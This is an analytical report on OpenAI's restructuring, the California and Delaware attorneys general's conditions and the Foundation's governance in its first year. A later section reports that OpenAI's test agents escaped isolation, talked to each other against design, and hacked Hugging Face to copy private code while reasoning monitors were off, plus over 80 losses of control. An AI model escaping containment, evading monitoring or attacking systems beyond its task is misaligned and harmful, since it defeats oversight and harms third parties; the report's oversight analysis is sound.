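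The choice of parties to the memorandum could complicate a lawsuit. The agreement is between the attorney general and the nonprofit, and OpenAI's lawyer signed for the nonprofit. But many of the promises, including the annual reports and the publication of the Charter, concern what the PBC will do. California might therefore have to sue the nonprofit for failing to make the PBC comply.

Both attorneys general can also use charity law, which applies independently of these agreements. In Delaware, the attorney general represents a nonprofit's beneficiaries, who here are all of humanity. Not For Private Gain argues that either office could intervene if the Foundation kept PBC directors who undermined the mission, or if the committee allowed a dangerous release for commercial reasons. But this authority is limited by the Foundation's own powers, as the group warned in its May 2025 letter. The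 attorneys general lost some of it when the nonprofit stopped managing the business.

The agreements compensate for this by giving the states more information:

- Senior PBC staff must be available to meet California's attorney general every quarter, and members of the Foundation's Mission & Strategy Committee twice a year.
- The Foundation must warn California at least 21 days before it approves certain major changes, such as a change of control, a new mission for the PBC or a material cut in the Class N rights. California does not count a notice as filed until it includes all the required information.
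- The attorney general can hire experts to review those transactions at the Foundation's expense.
- The PBC must publish a report at least once a year on its progress toward the mission, which Delaware law does not require of ordinary PBCs.

These tools suit corporate transactions better than safety decisions. The clause on experts does not cover a review of whether the committee should have stopped a model, so California would have to pay for that review itself or find another legal basis for billing OpenAI. The 21-day notice gives the state time to go to court, but no automatic veto. The annual report does not have to list the releases that the committee delayed or approved.

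Violations of the mission-only rule are also hard to prove, because they depend on what directors considered. If directors privately discussed revenue and then recorded a different reason, the attorney general might never know. Not For Private Gain asked the states to require written records of the committee's reasoning, made at the time of each important decision, but the memorandum does not require them.

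The Delaware statement imposes largely the same conditions. Its mission-only rule refers to "the PBC directors" rather than "the PBC Board", as California's does, which makes it a little clearer that the duty falls on each director, though a court might well treat the two as equivalent. Only California requires OpenAI to keep its headquarters in the state and to give notice before moving them. The main benefit of having both documents is that OpenAI cannot escape the shared conditions by persuading only one attorney general to drop them.

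### Who cannot enforce the terms

The California memorandum's terms apply only to its parties, so the twelve former employees cannot sue under it. Neither can current staff, ChatGPT users or members of the public. They can send evidence to an attorney general, who can decide not to act.

They can also write to the committee. Korbak, Wang and Balesni did so in October 2026, in *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, after OpenAI dismissed them from its safety staff. They warned that their dismissals had made former colleagues afraid to speak. The committee has authority to examine safety practices, but the memorandum does not require it to investigate such a complaint or reply to it.

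Shareholders have more legal power, since Delaware law lets them challenge PBC directors who disregard the company's public purpose, but few investors would sue a company for putting profit first. The Foundation is the exception, since it owns shares, has a duty to the mission and is a party to the contract that gives the committee its approval right. However, most of the Foundation's directors also sit on the PBC's board, so they would be suing themselves. That leaves the two attorneys general as the only enforcers independent of OpenAI.

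### Findings on tests 2 and 3

The recapitalization partly passes test 2. For safety and security decisions, the documents put the mission ahead of profit and give a committee outside the PBC the power to stop a release. This is a legal constraint, although how far it applies before a release is uncertain. The recapitalization fails the test's other requirement, that broad benefit come before financial gain. When the directors decide what to charge, whom to serve first or which laws to oppose, they can generally balance the mission against shareholders' interests.

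The recapitalization fails test 3. The stop-and-assist commitment survives in the Charter, which is more than the December 2024 plan offered, and the directors are still free to honor it. But the agreements do not clearly oblige OpenAI to keep the commitment, and the former employees doubted that it would do so once that became expensive. Removing the profit caps also gave investors more to lose if OpenAI keeps it.

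## How the conditions worked in the first year

The attorneys general gave the OpenAI Foundation a year to have a second director who did not also sit on the PBC's board. On 9 September 2026, seven weeks before the deadline, the Foundation appointed Paul Christiano, who led alignment research at OpenAI from 2017 to 2021. He also joined the Safety and Security Committee and attends the PBC's board meetings as a nonvoting observer.

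### The new directors

Christiano was a stronger choice than the condition required, since it set no standard for expertise. In November 2025 Not For Private Gain had urged the Foundation to find a new director who understood safety decisions. Christiano helped develop reinforcement learning from human feedback, a way of training models on people's judgments of the models' answers. He also advises the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, where he now recuses himself from model evaluations and anything involving OpenAI.

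The condition's wording leaves a small doubt about whether Christiano counts. Under paragraph 14 of the California Attorney General's memorandum, "at least one current NFP director", besides the committee's chair, will serve only on the nonprofit's board. If "current" refers to October 2025, one of the seven directors then on both boards should have left the PBC's board, and none did. If it refers to whoever is a director when the year ends, Christiano qualifies. The Delaware Department of Justice's summary of its own condition omits "current" and requires only two directors who are not on the PBC's board, which OpenAI now has.

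The lenient reading also makes more sense for California. Under the strict reading, OpenAI could have complied by moving an insider off one board, but not by hiring an outsider. Even *OpenAI Report Card*, which is critical of OpenAI, accepts that the appointment met the requirement.

Adding Christiano to the Foundation's board changed its balance very little. In July OpenAI had added two bank executives, David Vélez of Nubank and Robin Vince of BNY, to the boards of both the Foundation and the PBC. Nine of the Foundation's eleven directors therefore also sit on the PBC's board, compared with seven of eight when the recapitalization closed. Kolter, the only Foundation director not on both boards at that time, needed four of the others to win a majority vote, and he and Christiano together still need four of the directors who sit on both.

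The July appointments may also have made Altman harder to remove as chief executive. The PBC now has eight non-employee directors instead of six. If the October 2025 bylaws still apply, removing him takes six of their votes, up from four.

Both banks are OpenAI customers. By Not For Private Gain's count, six of the PBC's nine directors now have commercial ties to OpenAI or its market. OpenAI probably still meets the requirement for an independent majority, because the PBC's board decides who is independent and Altman is the only manager on it.

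*OpenAI Report Card* goes further and alleges "self-dealing". Its main example is a $20 billion contract with the chipmaker Cerebras, which OpenAI signed about two months after the California memorandum. Altman, OpenAI's president Greg Brockman and D'Angelo all held Cerebras shares. That is a serious conflict of interest, but it does not show that any of them steered the contract. The conflict would matter much less if they stayed out of the decision, but OpenAI has not published the details of its conflict-of-interest policy.

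### The annual report and the Foundation's staff

The PBC also had to publish a report on its progress toward the mission. Not For Private Gain had found none by early September 2026, and it is unclear whether OpenAI has published one since. The memorandum calls for reports "at least annually" without setting a date for the first. The natural deadline was late October, but OpenAI could argue that any date in 2026 would meet the requirement.

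The November 2025 statement also urged the Foundation to appoint a chief executive independent of the PBC, and to give the Safety and Security Committee full-time staff and outside experts. By early September 2026 the Foundation had no chief executive, and Not For Private Gain found no public evidence that anyone worked full-time on overseeing the PBC. The Foundation's first full-time hires, in March, were mostly for grantmaking.

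Taylor, who chairs both boards, seemed comfortable with this. He testified in the Musk trial in May that the PBC "ensures safety" and called the nonprofit a "grantmaking organization". His claim about safety is reasonable, since the PBC employs the safety researchers. But the committee is supposed to check their work, and a handful of part-time directors will struggle to do that alone.

None of this necessarily breaks the agreement. Under paragraph 13, the PBC must supply the people and resources that the Foundation reasonably requires, but the Foundation does not have to ask for them. If the Foundation never asked, the PBC kept its promise and the fault lies with the Foundation's directors, most of whom also run the PBC.

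Even the grantmaking began slowly. In March the Foundation planned to spend at least $1 billion over the following year, about 0.5% of its roughly $200 billion stake. Not For Private Gain points out that a private foundation would have to spend 5%, or about $10 billion. The comparison is a little harsh, because the Foundation's wealth is mostly shares in an unlisted company, and selling them would reduce its stake.

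### Whether OpenAI dropped safety from its mission

*OpenAI changed its mission statement 6 times in 9 years* (Gioino, 2026) compares the mission statements in OpenAI's tax filings. In the filings for 2022 and 2023, the mission was to build AI that "safely benefits humanity, unconstrained by a need to generate financial return". In the filing for 2024, released in November 2025, it is only to ensure that AGI benefits all of humanity.

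Most of the attention went to the word "safely" being dropped from the mission statement, but the dropped phrase about financial return is closer to what worried the twelve former employees. Alnoor Ebrahim, the Tufts University professor who first noticed the change, warned that it would be hard to hold the boards accountable for safety if their mission did not mention it.

However, the certificate of incorporation, not the tax filings, sets the mission that OpenAI's directors must legally serve, and Not For Private Gain found no public change to that mission after the recapitalization. The shorter wording that OpenAI adopted in its tax filings is one it had already used elsewhere for years.

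*OpenAI Report Card* misses this distinction when it says that OpenAI removed safety from its mission. Its summary also says that OpenAI has dissolved four safety teams since the restructuring. But its longer account spreads the dissolutions over roughly two years, so some must have happened before the restructuring.

It is unclear who wrote the site, but the most likely source is EyesOnOpenAI, a coalition of more than 60 California civic groups. Two details suggest this but don't prove it. The site mentions its authors' own letter to Bonta, and its complaint about Cerebras matches one that the coalition made to him, as Russell reported in *OpenAI skeptics ask Calif. AG Bonta to investigate execs' ties*.

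### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026, experimental OpenAI models escaped a testing environment and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI was running the models as agents, which carry out long tasks with little human direction. About 700 agents took part over roughly two and a half days, breaking into Hugging Face's servers and copying private code. OpenAI took about a week to realize its models were responsible, and did so only after Hugging Face disclosed the attack.

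For judging the conditions, the decisions that OpenAI's staff made beforehand matter more than the attack itself. Not For Private Gain pieced together the sequence:

- From 12 May, agents that OpenAI meant to keep apart were communicating with each other.
- On 27 June, staff linked suspicious activity to a test but advised that stopping it "was not required".
- On 4 July, agents crashed an internal server. OpenAI patched it and resumed testing three days later.

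OpenAI has monitors that read a model's written reasoning for signs of trouble, but it was not running them on these tests.

The episode closely resembles the earlier hypothetical of a dangerous experiment on an unreleased model, and it exposed the same weakness. Staff appear to have made the decisions in June and July, and there is no public evidence that the PBC's directors or the committee knew about them.

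Not For Private Gain rates OpenAI "potentially noncompliant" with the mission-only rule. The suspicion is fair, especially since one employee admitted that "related incidents have been happening for a while". But directors would have breached the rule only if they considered something other than the mission, and they may not have considered the decision at all. If so, the rule failed because the decision never reached the directors it governs.

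### What the committee did

The best evidence that the Safety and Security Committee uses its powers is Kolter's testimony in the Musk trial, two months before the attack. He said the committee had twice formally requested a delay to a model, and that its requests for more information had caused delays on many other occasions. He also said nobody had pushed back.

This suggests that the committee is more than a formality, at least for releases. But Kolter gave few details, and it is unclear whether the two formal requests came before or after the recapitalization. The committee had been able to delay models since September 2024, so the requests may reflect that existing power rather than the new conditions.

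Much less is known about testing. OpenAI has said the committee is overseeing the investigation into the attack, but has not said whether the committee knew about the earlier escapes. In August OpenAI paused some work on its next models, named Astra, until it could meet stricter security standards, and on 28 August it restarted its largest training run. It is not known whether the committee required the pause or approved the restart.

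The committee was also working with outdated rules. OpenAI promised in its Preparedness Framework to review the document at least once a year, but last revised it in April 2025. Not For Private Gain notes that the framework still does not mention the PBC or the committee's power to halt a model that meets the risk thresholds. OpenAI also left the safeguards for models with "critical" capabilities to a later update, which it had not written when it decided that Astra had reached that level in cybersecurity. In August, OpenAI promised to revise the framework.

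### The states respond

California opened an investigation in September. Bonta had subpoenaed OpenAI by 2 October, according to Duball's *OpenAI faces California DOJ subpoena amid growing cybersecurity incident notices*. He sued both the Foundation and the PBC on 16 November.

The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* accuses OpenAI of knowingly developing dangerous models without adequate safeguards while assuring the public that it tested them securely. It says OpenAI admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. That number is alarming but hard to interpret without knowing what OpenAI counted as a loss of control and how serious each case was.

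Bonta also alleges that OpenAI obstructed his investigation. He says it refused to give detailed information about all the incidents it knew of, and answered his subpoenas with public material, blog posts and a few dozen redacted messages.

The suit rests on California's Unfair Competition Law, which covers unfair, unlawful and deceptive business practices, and on public nuisance law. *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents* (Smalley, 2026) reports that Bonta wants a court order against the practices, repayment of money that people and organizations lost, and penalties of $2,500 per violation from each defendant. If each of 80 losses of control counted as one violation by each defendant, the penalties would total only $400,000. A court could count violations differently, for example by the number of customers misled, but the order could easily matter more to OpenAI than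 the penalties.

The suit does not look like an attempt to enforce the memorandum. The complaint's introduction never mentions it, and the two statutes on the cover have nothing to do with contracts or charities. Those statutes help Bonta because they let him sue the PBC directly, although only the nonprofit signed the memorandum, and do not require him to prove what any director was thinking. But a case on these grounds may leave the mission-only rule and the committee's approval right untested in court.

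The alleged obstruction could still violate the memorandum. Paragraph 18 commits OpenAI to giving the attorney general "timely information about its operations" for their regular meetings. If Bonta can prove that OpenAI withheld information about incidents, he would have a good argument that it broke that promise too.

OpenAI responded that it had published a technical report, commissioned an independent one, notified affected organizations and strengthened its safeguards. It complained that the suit "appears to single out OpenAI" over a problem that every major lab has found. That complaint is partly justified, since models from Anthropic and Meta also broke into other organizations' systems during tests. *California sues OpenAI over AI agents' summer hacking spree* (Johnson, 2026) adds that outside evaluators have told Congress that many leading developers rely mainly on other AI systems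 to monitor models under test. But Not For Private Gain argues convincingly that OpenAI's incident was the most serious, and OpenAI's statement did not directly answer the charge that the company withheld information.

Delaware has moved more cautiously. *Delaware DOJ launches probe of OpenAI following Hugging Face hack* (Baker, 2026) reports that the state's Department of Justice served OpenAI with an investigative subpoena. A subpoena demands evidence but does not accuse anyone of breaking the law.

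Other states are more concerned about ordinary users of ChatGPT. Florida sued OpenAI in June, and Fortune (2026) reported that several states had subpoenaed the company about user safety. The memorandum's condition on this subject is weak. Paragraph 12 commits OpenAI to "continue to undertake measures" to reduce risks to teenagers and others, but doesn't require the measures to work. OpenAI introduced a version of ChatGPT for teenagers in August, so it has probably complied even if its critics are right that the protections are inadequate.

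### A pause in training, outside assessors and departures

The August pause is the best evidence in OpenAI's favor, and Not For Private Gain treats it as a sign that the Preparedness Framework still has some force. On 18 August OpenAI said that some Astra training and testing met the new security standard, but that a significant number of other runs were still on hold.

Delaying work on its next models sets OpenAI back against its competitors, so the pause suggests that safety can outweigh speed there, although it came only after the attack. The pause is weaker evidence that the states' conditions work, because managers may have chosen it themselves and could choose differently next time, particularly once the investigations are over. If the committee ordered it, OpenAI could strengthen its case considerably by saying so.

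In November OpenAI also gave outsiders a closer look at its work. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* names four organizations, Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce, that will examine its models' alignment, its safeguards and its monitoring from inside the company. They can publish their findings, although OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for delays. The assessors could find the sort of problem that staff missed before the Hugging Face attack. But the states' conditions do not require the program, so OpenAI could probably end it without breaking them.

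OpenAI has lost experienced safety staff. Its head of safety systems announced days before the attack that he was leaving, and Not For Private Gain describes "significant turnover" among the company's safety specialists.

People leave technology companies for many reasons, so departures alone do not show that OpenAI cares less about safety. Departures matter more here because the committee has no known staff of its own and depends on employees to raise problems.

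### What a stock-market listing would test

OpenAI's finance chief told employees in August that the company would go public in 2027 or sooner. State attorneys general have asked the Securities and Exchange Commission to scrutinize the plan. They argue that state pension funds would probably be "forced buyers" of the shares through pooled investments, according to Bloomberg Government's *State Legal Leaders Seek SEC Probe of OpenAI's Public Offering*.

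The first question about a listing is whether the Foundation would keep its control. Not For Private Gain wants OpenAI to confirm that the Class N stock will keep its powers and that the committee's contract with the PBC will remain in force. If the listing required new voting shares or weaker Class N rights, the Foundation would generally have to approve the change. The nine directors who sit on both boards would then decide for the Foundation whether to accept terms they had presumably approved for the PBC.

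A public offering would also put more pressure on the directors. Halting a release could cut OpenAI's market value by billions of dollars in a day, and the mission-only rule would require them to ignore that loss. But the public might learn more about how OpenAI works, because companies that sell shares to the public have to disclose important contracts and their directors' conflicts of interest. A prospectus could reveal the terms of the Foundation's warrant and perhaps the contract that defines the committee's approval right.
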